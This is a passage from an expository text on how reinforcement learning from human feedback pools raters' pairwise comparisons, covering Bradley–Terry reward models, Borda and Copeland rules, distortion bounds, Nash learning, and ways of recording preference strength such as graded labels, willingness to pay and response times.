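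The experiment's version with a vulnerable minority also mentioned both a seven-to-three split and the minority's stronger reasons, while the control version mentioned neither. Some participants may have turned against voting because they already knew who would win. A control version with the same split and equal stakes would have separated the effect of the split from the effect of the stakes. In the story about the software company, the three people who did the work may also have seemed more deserving, which is different from having more at stake.

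The results do not show that people would accept unequal votes either, since the participants could not choose a weighted vote. Consensus protects a minority by giving each person a veto, without anyone having to say how much one person's interests count against another's. Ten people choosing a restaurant can talk until they agree, but a city deciding whether to allow taller buildings cannot wait for every homeowner and renter to agree. If the city requires unanimity, the buildings will stay as they are, and the renters will lose as they do under majority rule.

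The participants' preference for consensus also does not show that consensus leads to higher welfare. The stories leave out how much the majority cares, and if the seven diners strongly wanted sushi while the three others merely disliked it, a vote might do more good. The participants had no stake in these disputes either. Bor and colleagues expect that people with something to gain would lean towards whichever rule favoured them, so some of those who chose consensus might have called for a vote if they had been among the seven.

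## What is lost when comparisons from many raters are pooled

Developers of an AI system ask thousands of raters to judge its answers, then train it to give more answers of the kind raters preferred. The raters never meet, so the developers have to settle their disagreements without waiting for consensus. When raters want different things, pooling their judgments amounts to holding a vote, and the data, like ballots, leave out how much each choice mattered.

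### From comparisons to a trained system

A rater reads a prompt (a request) and two answers to it, then picks the better one. Suppose the prompt is "Are these two medicines safe to take together?" Answer x is short and reassuring, and answer y lists every known interaction. Most raters find x slightly more pleasant to read, but those who take the medicines need y.

The developers then fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a score. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater picks x over y depends on the difference between their scores:

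chance of picking x = σ(score of x − score of y), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. In effect it treats all the raters as one person who sometimes makes mistakes, so if 40% of raters choose y, that counts as evidence that the two answers are close in quality. The reward model is usually a neural network, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen.

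In the last step, the developers train the AI system to give answers with high scores, minus a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the result of perfect training:

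new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(score / λ)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ is 0.5 and x scores 1 more than y, training multiplies the odds of x against y by e², or about 7.4. An answer that the starting system never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but produces the same trained system in the analyses below.

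### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option it beats on a ballot. The equivalent for pairwise data is the Borda score, the share of comparisons an answer wins against randomly drawn alternatives. A fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda scores. The proof assumes a single prompt, unlimited comparisons, pairs whose two answers are drawn independently from the same distribution, and a model that can give each answer any score.

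Consider how one answer's score moves during fitting. Each comparison that x wins pulls its score up by the chance that the model gave to a loss. Each comparison that x loses pulls the score down by the chance that the model gave to a win. The pulls cancel when x has won exactly as many comparisons as the model predicted. At the best fit, then, for every answer x:

Borda score of x = average over z of σ(score of x − score of z)

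where z is a randomly drawn alternative. The right-hand side is the same function for every answer, and it always rises with the score of x. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, and vice versa. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and co-authors pointed out in 2023 that it applies to the training of AI systems.

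An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with. If the data contain fifty paraphrases of one answer, every other answer's score depends mostly on how it does against those paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

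Real reward models also can't score each answer independently, because one set of parameters produces all the scores. In 2024, Ge and co-authors proved that a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can even rank y above x when every rater prefers x to y. This can happen when comparisons involving other answers outweigh the unanimous one in the fit.

Many developers also replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the model. Halpern and colleagues show that this changes the voting rule behind the scores to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. A 51% win then counts as much as a 99% one.

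### Different populations, same data

Suppose that each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model of her own. She picks x over y with probability σ(β × (her utility for x − her utility for y)), where β is her choice sharpness, which sets how reliably she picks the answer she values more. Let β be 5, and let the raters of the two answers about medicines have these preferences:

| Raters | Difference in utility | Chance of picking x |
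|---|---|---|
| 70% | x better by 0.3 | 81.8% |
| 30% | y better by 0.9 | 1.1% |
| Average | y better by 0.06 | 57.6% |

Answer x wins 57.6% of the comparisons, but y has the higher average utility, because the 30% of raters who prefer y do so by 0.9, while the 70% who prefer x do so by only 0.3 (0.3 × 0.9 is more than 0.7 × 0.3). In a second population, everyone agrees that x is better by 0.061, and x again wins 57.6% of the comparisons. If each rater gives one judgment, the two populations produce the same data, no matter how many raters the developers recruit. The right answer is y for the first population and x for the second, so no method of analysis can be right for both.

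The shape of σ causes the problem. The 30% care three times as much as the 70%, but they choose their preferred answer only 49 percentage points above an even split, compared with 32 points for the 70%. A rater who already picks y almost every time can't show a stronger preference by picking it much more often. Halpern and colleagues note that the average win rate would identify the better answer if the probability of picking an answer rose linearly with the difference in utility.

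Because σ is nearly a straight line over small differences, the pooled result can reflect the strength of preferences better when raters are less reliable. If the same raters were much less reliable, with β = 1, the 70% would pick x only 57.4% of the time and the 30% would pick y 71.1% of the time, so y would win 51.1% of the comparisons. Errors provide information about intensity because people make fewer of them when the difference is large. If the raters never made mistakes, x would win 70% of the comparisons, as in an ordinary majority vote.

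This information is reliable only to the extent that every rater has the same β. A rater who cares a great deal but reads the answers in a hurry makes the same choices as one who hardly cares. The theorems that follow also assume that all raters share the same β.

### How much any rule must lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the loss can get. They give every rater a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and let her choose as above. They measure the loss by distortion, as with ballots, and assume unlimited comparisons. If each rater gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

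(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. With β = 5 it is 2.53.

The proof uses a population in which 2.5% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 97.5% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. When the special answer is compared with another, the small group nearly always picks it, while the large group picks the other one 51.2% of the time. The two effects cancel, so every answer wins half its comparisons against every other. The data are therefore pure noise, and a rule can find the special answer only by luck. Yet the special answer has an average utility of about 0.025, while every other answer averages less than 0.01.

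In this population, the small group has 100 times as much at stake as the large one, but each of its raters moves the win rates only about 39 times as much as a rater in the large group. The distortion is the ratio of those two figures.

Gölz and colleagues show that the limit also holds when raters give two or more comparisons each, provided the rule rarely chooses an answer that loses to every other answer by majority. The standard method and most familiar voting rules meet this condition. A more sophisticated rule could use patterns within each rater's choices. Developers could estimate a rater's utilities directly if they could ask her about the same pair many times and her errors were independent.

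A factor of 2.53 is small compared with the distortion of ordinary ballots, which grows with the number of options or has no limit. Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, at which raters pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. The limit is then 2.34, which they call "quite reasonable".

The limit is much less reassuring when stakes are very unequal, because the largest stake has to fit between 0 and 1. Suppose some raters have 100 times as much at stake as others, like the renters in the housing referendum. Their stake becomes 1 and everyone else's becomes 0.01. If a person with 0.01 at stake still picks her preferred answer nine times out of ten, β must be about 220, and the best possible guarantee allows a loss by a factor of 110. The limit is reassuring only if people with little at stake choose almost at random.

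### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Scores can't represent this because they put the answers in a single order. A maximal lottery instead picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average in majority comparisons. In this example, each answer has a one-third chance. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it.

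Munos and co-authors proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which applies this idea to training. Developers look for a system whose answers raters would prefer to any rival system's at least half the time. In practice, they approximate this system by training it against versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves exactly the lowest possible distortion.

Their proof is short. With β = 5, a rater's chance of picking x over y satisfies

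chance of picking x − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 × (utility of x) − 0.493 × (utility of y)

where 1.25 is the slope of her choice curve at its steepest point, β/4, and 0.493 is σ(5) − 1/2, the most that any difference in utility can move her from an even split. This inequality has no curves in it, so it also holds for averages over all raters. Now let x come from the maximal lottery and let y be the best answer. The lottery wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left-hand side is at least 0 on average. The lottery's average utility must therefore be at least 0.493/1.25 of the best answer's, which gives the factor of 2.53.

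Even with this guarantee, Nash learning can miss the answer that does the most good. When the only choices are the two answers about medicines, it picks x, as standard training does, because x wins 57.6% of the comparisons. The guarantee protects against larger losses that can build up when there are more answers.

### How close the Borda count comes

If developers dropped the penalty for departing from the starting system, standard training would always give the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that this answer's distortion is at most the square of the limit for any rule. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, show that it is also at most twice that limit, a better guarantee once β exceeds about 3.8. The best guarantees so far are:

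| β | Chance of picking the best answer over the worst | Lowest possible distortion, attained by Nash learning | Guarantee for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

For large β, the Borda count can lose a factor close to β, so Nash learning's advantage in the worst case approaches a factor of two.

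Alipour and Goyal study voters who rank all the options with random errors of this kind. Their results reverse the classical order, in which plurality did better than the Borda count. With errors, the Copeland rule has the same guarantee as Borda. Plurality can lose a factor of more than 70 at β = 5 if there are enough options, because similar options can split the votes that one of them would have won. Choosing a random voter's favourite can lose a factor close to the number of options. Errors help the Borda count because they reveal how much a voter values her second choice. It will rarely swap places with her favourite if she values it far less, but will do so half the time if she values the two equally.

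Some of Nash learning's advantage comes from using chance. Alipour and Goyal prove that for large β, a deterministic rule that looks only at rounded majority margins can't guarantee a distortion below about 5β/8, compared with β/2 for the maximal lottery.

When raters make no errors, the developers need another source of information. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) assumes honest rankings but describes each answer by d features, such as brevity or detail. Each rater gives every feature a weight, and her utility for an answer is the weighted sum of its features. A randomized rule that uses the features can then keep distortion to the order of √d. The distortion of the best deterministic rule is somewhere between the orders of d² and d³. These limits do not depend on the number of answers, which matters because a prompt has practically endless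 possible answers.

A reward model can have thousands of features, though, and √d is more than 50 when d is 2,880. But the worst cases may be rare. Ge and colleagues tested their rules on film ratings and opinions about abortion, and found that the possible loss, given the rankings, shrank as they added features. They assume that each rater's weights sum to 1, so their guarantees, like those for ballots on a common scale, do not cover raters who have more at stake on everything.

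### Staying close to the starting system

The guarantee for the Borda count assumes that training can pick any answer. The KL penalty restricts that choice, which can make the outcome much worse. Gölz and colleagues treat the penalty as a limit on how far the new system may move from the old one, which leads to the same systems. They measure the loss against the best system within that limit, so the loss does not count answers that training could not reach.

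Their main example has three answers. With β = 5, it might look like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of raters | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Wins against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

A is worth more than six times as much as B on average and wins 71% of their direct comparisons. But B does slightly better against C, because the few raters who love B always choose it, while the many who prefer A to B choose C over both. If C appears in the data 200 times as often as A or B, nearly all comparisons involving A or B are against C. B then has the higher Borda score, so the reward model ranks it above A.

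This would do no harm if the trained system could give C, which has the highest score. But suppose the starting system gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C. Training can't make C common without exceeding the limit, though a moderate limit still allows it to shift nearly all the probability to either A or B. Training shifts it to B, so the average utility is 0.03 when it could have been 0.194, which is 6.5 times as high.

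In an example of the same type with β = 10, the loss is a factor of about 500. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning avoids this problem because it compares the new system only with other systems within the limit. Those systems also give A or B, so the result depends on direct comparisons between A and B, which A wins. Nash learning's guarantee is the same for every limit and every starting system.

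The loss can be unbounded if developers choose the two answers in each pair together instead of drawing them independently. Gölz and colleagues suggest this may be a problem for Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI systems. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to their choices to produce a public ranking. It shows new and highly ranked systems more often, so the pairs are not drawn independently. The theorem shows that this could make the ranking badly wrong, but it isn't evidence that this has happened.

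The bad examples for training need a strange combination. C has to fill the comparison data, although the starting system hardly ever produces it. To make the loss at β = 10 as large as 500, C must appear more than 20,000 times as often as A or B. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the data match the starting system. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, supplied an answer. They analyse standard training with one addition, clipping, which keeps the fitted scores within a set range. Apart from logarithmic factors, and for a representative range of penalties, they find a distortion of the order of

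β × B

where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the starting system's output. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is 3. If the ratio can reach 8,000, B is only 9. A vast mismatch is therefore needed before the loss becomes extreme.

When the two distributions match, standard training has a distortion of order β, the same order as Nash learning. Developers can come close to a match by asking raters to compare answers that the starting system produced, but they can't count on one if they reuse comparisons of another system's answers. The result shows that standard training does not always collapse when raters disagree. However, every rule still shares a loss that is large if β is large, and the distortions of standard training and Nash learning may differ by a sizeable constant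 factor.

### Following the majority on each pair

A different approach is to ask when comparisons do reveal the answer with the highest average utility, and to design the fit for those cases. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, start by working out whom the standard fit favours. They describe each answer by a list of features and each rater by her weights on them, as Ge and colleagues do, but let raters differ in how strongly they feel. If the differences between the answers in a pair follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights point in the same direction as a weighted average of the raters' own weights. Each rater counts in proportion to the variance of her choices:

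chance of picking x × (1 − chance of picking x)

averaged over all pairs. This is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same answer 99% of the time. The fit therefore discounts people who feel strongly.

Pooling limits the influence of the raters who care most, but Aouad and colleagues overstate this effect when they conclude that it ignores them. Even a passionate rater finds some pairs close, and for very strong preferences the discount from pooling only cancels out the extra strength. Beyond a certain point, raters therefore have roughly equal influence, however strong their preferences. If one rater's utilities are spread over a typical range of 1, a rater with the same tastes and ten times the strength has about 1.9 times as much influence on the result, and so does one with a hundred times the strength.

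The usual way to train a reward model favors scores that predict how often raters choose each answer. The sign estimator instead looks for scores whose order disagrees with as few choices as possible, which favors ranking each pair as the majority does. This works if opinions are symmetric around the average, meaning that for every rater who values x over y by some amount more than average, another values it by the same amount less than average. If x and y are equally good on average, these raters cancel out and x wins exactly half the time. If x then becomes better for everyone by the same amount, it wins more than half the time. So under this symmetry, the majority is always right about which answer has the higher average utility.

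The standard fit can go wrong even under this condition. Suppose β is 1, every rater values B at 2 and C at 0, and half of them value A at 4.4 while the other half value it at 0. A has the highest average utility, 2.2:

| Comparison | Winner | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | 51.8% |
| A against C | A | 74.4% |
| B against C | B | 88.1% |

If all pairs are equally common, B has the highest Borda score because it beats C so reliably, and the standard fit ranks it first. The sign estimator correctly ranks A first. It removes the Borda count's penalty on answers that divide opinion.

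The method doesn't help in the example with the two medicines, where 70% of raters lean slightly towards x and 30% lean strongly towards y. The preferences are not symmetric, and the majority is wrong. Aouad and colleagues criticise the standard fit with a similar example, in which 70% of people have a preference of strength 1 for one option and 30% have a far stronger preference for the other. The first option wins more than 51% of the comparisons however strong the minority's preference is, so the loss has no limit. But the sign estimator also follows the majority and makes the same mistake. As in the housing referendum, the strong feelings are mainly in the minority.

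When opinions are symmetric and utilities add up features, the sign estimator's error falls at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. About eight times as many comparisons should therefore be enough to halve it. Methods that estimate the whole distribution of opinions usually need far more data as the number of features rises.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated raters, each based on one American's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave a summary of each person's answers to GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, and recorded how likely it was to prefer one answer over another in that role. The test covered 43,834 pairs from a collection that the AI company Anthropic had assembled. From these probabilities they calculated the utilities of each simulated rater, and then checked how well each method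 recovered the average from a sample of single choices:

| | Standard fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between fitted and true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked in the wrong order | about 12% | 8% |

The simulated raters' opinions were not symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its main assumption. It also did better than an approach that sorts raters into two, three or five groups and fits a reward model to each, even though that approach needs data on which choices came from the same person.

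On a typical pair, two simulated raters differed by only about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to pick a given answer. The sign estimator's advantage grew when Aouad and colleagues exaggerated the differences between raters, but they did so by multiplying every rater's distance from the average by the same factor, which does not create a small group with far more at stake than the rest. The true utilities also came from the language model's own probabilities, so a simulated rater who chose decisively counted as one who cared a lot. Nobody has checked whether human raters who choose decisively also care more.

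## Recording how strongly raters prefer an answer

Choices alone leave out much of how strongly raters feel. Developers can also ask raters to grade the difference between answers, ask how much money the better answer is worth to them, time their decisions, or ask the same rater several questions. Each method gives some information about intensity, but adding up utilities also requires one rater's numbers to mean the same as another's.

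### Graded labels

Suppose a rater picks an answer and adds that it is "slightly better" or "much better". Developers fit a reward model by minimising a loss, a number that is larger when the model's scores fit the raters' choices badly. If s is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, the standard loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(s)

The grade can change this in two ways:

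loss with a margin = −log σ(s − m)

loss with a weight = −w × log σ(s)

Both m and w are larger for stronger grades. A margin requires the chosen answer to have a longer lead before the loss becomes small. A weight makes one comparison count as w comparisons. The table shows how hard a single comparison pulls the two scores apart when m and w are 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better":

| Grade | Current lead (s) | Pull without grades | Pull with a margin | Pull with a weight |
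|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Much better | 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Slightly better | 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Much better | 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The two methods can give opposite results when raters disagree. Suppose 70% of raters call x slightly better than y, and 30% call y much better than x. With weights, x gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and y gets 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so y scores higher. With margins, x leads by 1.3, up from 0.85 without any grades. Under the margin loss, the pull of one comparison never exceeds 1, however large the margin, so x would stay ahead even if "slightly better" had no margin and "much better" had an enormous one. Margins widen the gap between answers when most raters agree, but they do little for a minority that cares a lot.

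Meta used a margin in 2023 to train the reward models for Llama 2. Raters chose among four grades of preference, and the margin improved accuracy mainly on pairs with a clear difference. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 in 2024 because the benefit shrank as the amount of data grew. That same year, NVIDIA compared the options on HelpSteer2, its dataset of graded comparisons, and got the best results from weights. These tests measured how often a reward model picks the better answer, so they don't show whether grades help when some raters have more at stake than others.

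Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of the grades. Their method puts comparisons into groups, for instance all those by one rater, and sorts each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. It then trains the reward model to reproduce that order. For a group of two comparisons, where the stronger has a lead of s₁ and the weaker a lead of s₂, training maximises

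e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The first factor is large when the stronger preference has the longer lead. The 1 in each denominator stands for a lead of zero, so the model also has to put the chosen answer ahead in both comparisons. If the group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the standard one.

They tested the method on MultiPref, a public collection of about 10,500 pairs of answers. Four of its 227 raters judged each pair and called their preference slight or clear. Kaufmann and colleagues trained on one randomly drawn judgment per pair and scored the reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate set of test questions:

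| Measure of strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (standard loss) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| The rater's own grade | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

Using the raters' own grades added 0.6 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. One reason may be that most grades were "slight", so a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different grade. Using agreement scores instead helped more, matching the standard method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. This requires four judgments per pair, but the extra judgments alone don't explain the gain, because using the same agreement scores as target probabilities in the standard loss added only half a point.

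Neither measure makes raters comparable. One person's "clear" may be another's "slight", so Kaufmann and colleagues sort grades only within each rater's own comparisons. This removes differences in how people use the words, along with any real differences in how much they care. Agreement has a worse problem, because it measures intensity only where people want the same thing. If two raters clearly prefer x and two clearly prefer y, the agreement score is 0, the same as if all four were indifferent.

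### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked raters for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They used dollar amounts because $5 is five times $1, while "much better" is not a fixed multiple of "slightly better".

Their argument for doing so applies even when only one person's preferences count. Suppose system A avoids a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 to its developer, and system B improves the style of two other answers, each worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is much better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best system if it uses only data on which answer is better for each prompt. In their proof, one system is better on a first prompt and another is better on a second. Two developers prefer the same answer to each prompt, but one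 cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Because their choices are identical, any method must select the same system for both, just as a voting rule must give the same result in the two towns.

Choice rates don't reveal these differences either. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Yet training trades some prompts off against others. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during direct preference optimization, the loss fell overall but rose on 27 of them.

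Whitfill and Slocum hired five raters, who gave more than 25,000 values for pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The raters reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than only choosing an answer. They did not have to pay the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between stated and actual payments, though that research did not concern AI answers.

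The amounts enter training through a squared error:

loss = (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer − amount)²

If several people put amounts on their preferences between the same two answers, the best-fitting gap in scores is the average of those amounts, with preferences for the second answer counted as negative. In the example with two medicines, suppose the 70% who prefer x would pay $0.30 for it and the 30% who prefer y would pay $0.90. The average favours y by $0.06, so the reward model ranks y first, which is correct if a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

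In the most direct test, raters compared two systems that differed on only three prompts. They gave a choice and an amount for each prompt, then said which system they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured a system the rater liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, amounts gave the right result 92% of the time and choices 33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because both methods count as right when the rater is indifferent. So people's amounts fit their own overall judgments fairly well, but this doesn't test whether one person's amounts are comparable with another's.

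Whitfill and Slocum also trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the full set of real judgments:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of test prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

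The pattern is weak evidence that amounts shift training towards important differences. Both systems agree with the raters only slightly more often than chance, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for these figures. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for departing from the starting system. With the penalty at a tenth of its original weight, training on amounts reached 65% on the first measure and training on choices reached 50%. At two and a half times the original weight, both fell to 34%.

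In a simulation, another reward model supplied the exact strength of preference for every pair. Training on these strengths achieved a 50% higher average reward than training on choices, and did better after 2,000 steps than training on choices did after 14,000. This gain is roughly an upper limit, because the simulated labels were perfect and real raters are less consistent. When several raters judged the same small set, they agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

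### Whether money measures the same thing for everyone

As with vote buying, poorer people may offer less for an improvement that matters just as much to them. In the medicine example, suppose the 30% who need answer y are poorer, and a dollar is worth twice as much to them. They would then offer $0.45 instead of $0.90, and the average would favour x by $0.075, although y still does more good.

Whitfill and Slocum divide the amounts each rater offers by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. If a rich rater offers ten times as much as a poor one for every improvement, the two get identical numbers after the division. But a rater who has ten times as much at stake on every prompt also offers ten times as much, and the division erases that difference too. The adjusted amounts still show which prompts matter most to each person but, like an equal budget of voting credits,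 can't show who has more at stake overall.

For some of the data, raters valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement, which counted as 1. This avoids money, but the values are comparable between raters only if the reference improvement is worth the same to all of them. A developer could choose a reference for which that is plausible and adopt the assumption as a convention, much as List suggested for utility in general. Whitfill and Slocum don't need this convention, because they aim to serve one developer's preferences and treat differences in scale between raters as a nuisance. Those differences matter more to someone who wants to maximise the raters' total utility.

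### Response time

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person keeps a running tally of evidence while comparing two options. The tally starts at 0 and moves at random, but it drifts towards the option she prefers, at a speed v equal to the difference in utility. She picks x when the tally reaches b and y when it reaches −b, so b measures how cautious she is. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

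chance of picking x = σ(2bv)

Her average time follows from the fact that the tally moves v per unit of time on average:

average time = b × (chance of picking x − chance of picking y) / v

The raters of the two medicine answers had a choice sharpness β of 5, which corresponds to b = 2.5. In arbitrary units of time, the model predicts:

| Strength of preference (v) | Chance of picking the preferred answer | Average time |
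|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81.8% | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 98.9% | 2.7 |
| 1.8 | 99.99% | 1.4 |

When preference strength doubles from 0.9 to 1.8, the choices hardly change, but the average response time falls by half. Response times can therefore distinguish between strong preferences that lead to nearly the same choices.

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this to estimate a population's average preference from a single choice by each anonymous rater. They convert each response time into a weight, which is high for quick answers and close to zero for slow ones. They make the weight positive if the rater picked x and negative if she picked y, then average over all raters. A single response time is weak evidence of one rater's preference, since even an indifferent rater is sometimes quick. But the formula for the weights makes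 each rater's expected contribution equal to her v, whatever v is, so the average over many raters approaches the average preference. With enough raters in the medicines example, the estimate would favour y by 0.06, although x wins most of the comparisons.

The weights depend on b, which the developers don't know, so Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the quickest answers. Over a very short time, random movement affects the tally much more than drift does, so the frequency of very quick answers depends mostly on how far away the boundary is. If utilities add up features and all raters share the same b, the method finds the best answer as the data grow. Its distortion is then 1, whereas methods that use one choice per rater can't guarantee less than 2.53 at β = 5. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has a related result for models that adapt to a new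 type of rater from examples. Choices alone are not always enough for this, but choices with response times are, again assuming one fixed boundary for everyone.

Raters' preference strengths can be compared because the method assumes they share a boundary, b, which is the amount of evidence they need before deciding. Suppose a rater with a weak preference needs only half as much evidence as everyone else. If the developers apply the others' b to her, she counts as if her preference were about three times as strong as it is. Very quick answers also dominate the estimate. An answer that takes a tenth of an indifferent rater's average time gets nearly 60 times the weight of one that takes all of it. Someone who clicks on the first answer without reading could therefore badly distort the estimate. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time, and they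 discuss adjustments. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) offers a loss under which small errors in the model of response times do not bias the fitted rewards, but the error from a rater who never read the answers would not be small.

Echenique and colleagues tested their estimator on 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. They sampled up to 5,000 choices, ignored who made them, and estimated the average weights that people placed on money and delay. The target weights came from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. The estimated weights pointed about 4° away from the target, compared with about 6.5° for the standard fit, so both were close. The test shows that response times can partly replace knowing who made which choice, but because the target came from a model fitted to choices, it doesn't provide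 independent evidence that people who choose faster care more.

AI answers take much longer to read than two sums of money. In the MultiPref data, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the typical rater's response times correlated at 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.08 with how strongly the four raters agreed. Among texts of similar length, the second correlation weakened to −0.05. The reward model that used response times scored 47.2% on RewardBench 2, slightly worse than one that used a random order and more than five points worse than the standard method.

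These times may be unusually uninformative because they covered the whole task, in which raters also graded the strength of their preference, judged several qualities separately and gave reasons. A website that shows two short answers and records when the user clicks might get better data. In simulations where response times did reflect strength, ResponseRank matched the standard method's accuracy with 61–83% of the data. So far, though, only one of these tests has used real judgments of AI answers, and in that test the response times provided nothing useful.

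### Several answers from the same person

If each rater makes a comparison only once, developers can't tell whether everyone is indifferent or the raters are evenly split between strong opposing preferences, because both produce a 50–50 result. If each rater makes the same comparison twice and her errors are independent, indifferent raters repeat their first choice half the time, while those with strong preferences nearly always do.

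The difference matters especially to developers who care about more than the average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to every rater with an answer worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both answers average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one rater from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second. A developer who wants to avoid leaving some people badly off would choose the first, and to do that needs to know how utilities vary among raters.

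Repeating one question still doesn't settle which answer has the higher average utility. Here are three populations with β = 5, including the two that one comparison could not tell apart in the medicines example:

| Population | Better on average | x wins | Same choice twice | x chosen three times out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer x by 0.3, 30% prefer y by 0.9 | y | 57.6% | 78% | 38% |
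| All prefer x by 0.061 | x | 57.6% | 51% | 19% |
| Half prefer x by 0.57, half prefer y by 0.27 | x | 57.6% | 78% | 43% |

A second answer separates the first two populations, but separating the first from the last takes a third answer. More complicated populations could require even more repetitions, and real people would remember what they said the first time.

Asking a rater about different pairs can reveal more if something connects her answers. Halpern and colleagues report two results, by Chidambaram and co-authors and by Ge, Halpern and co-authors, for models in which a rater's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, so the same few weights affect all her choices. If she prefers the more detailed answer on one prompt and the more cautious answer on another, the developers learn something about how those tastes go together. Under some further conditions on the population,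 two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. Chidambaram and co-authors assume Bradley–Terry errors, and Ge and co-authors assume no errors.

Asking for the best of three answers also shows which preferences the same raters hold together. Suppose one population is split evenly between raters who rank three answers A, B, C and raters who rank them C, B, A, while in another population all six possible rankings are equally common. Both populations split evenly on every pair. But when raters pick the best of three, nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second does. Cherapanamjeri and co-authors show that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three choices can identify the distribution of utilities almost completely, a result Halpern and colleagues also describe.

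None of these questions alone puts raters on a common scale. As with single comparisons, developers can treat consistent answers as a sign of intensity only if they assume that every rater has the same β. The response-time method similarly assumes a common b.

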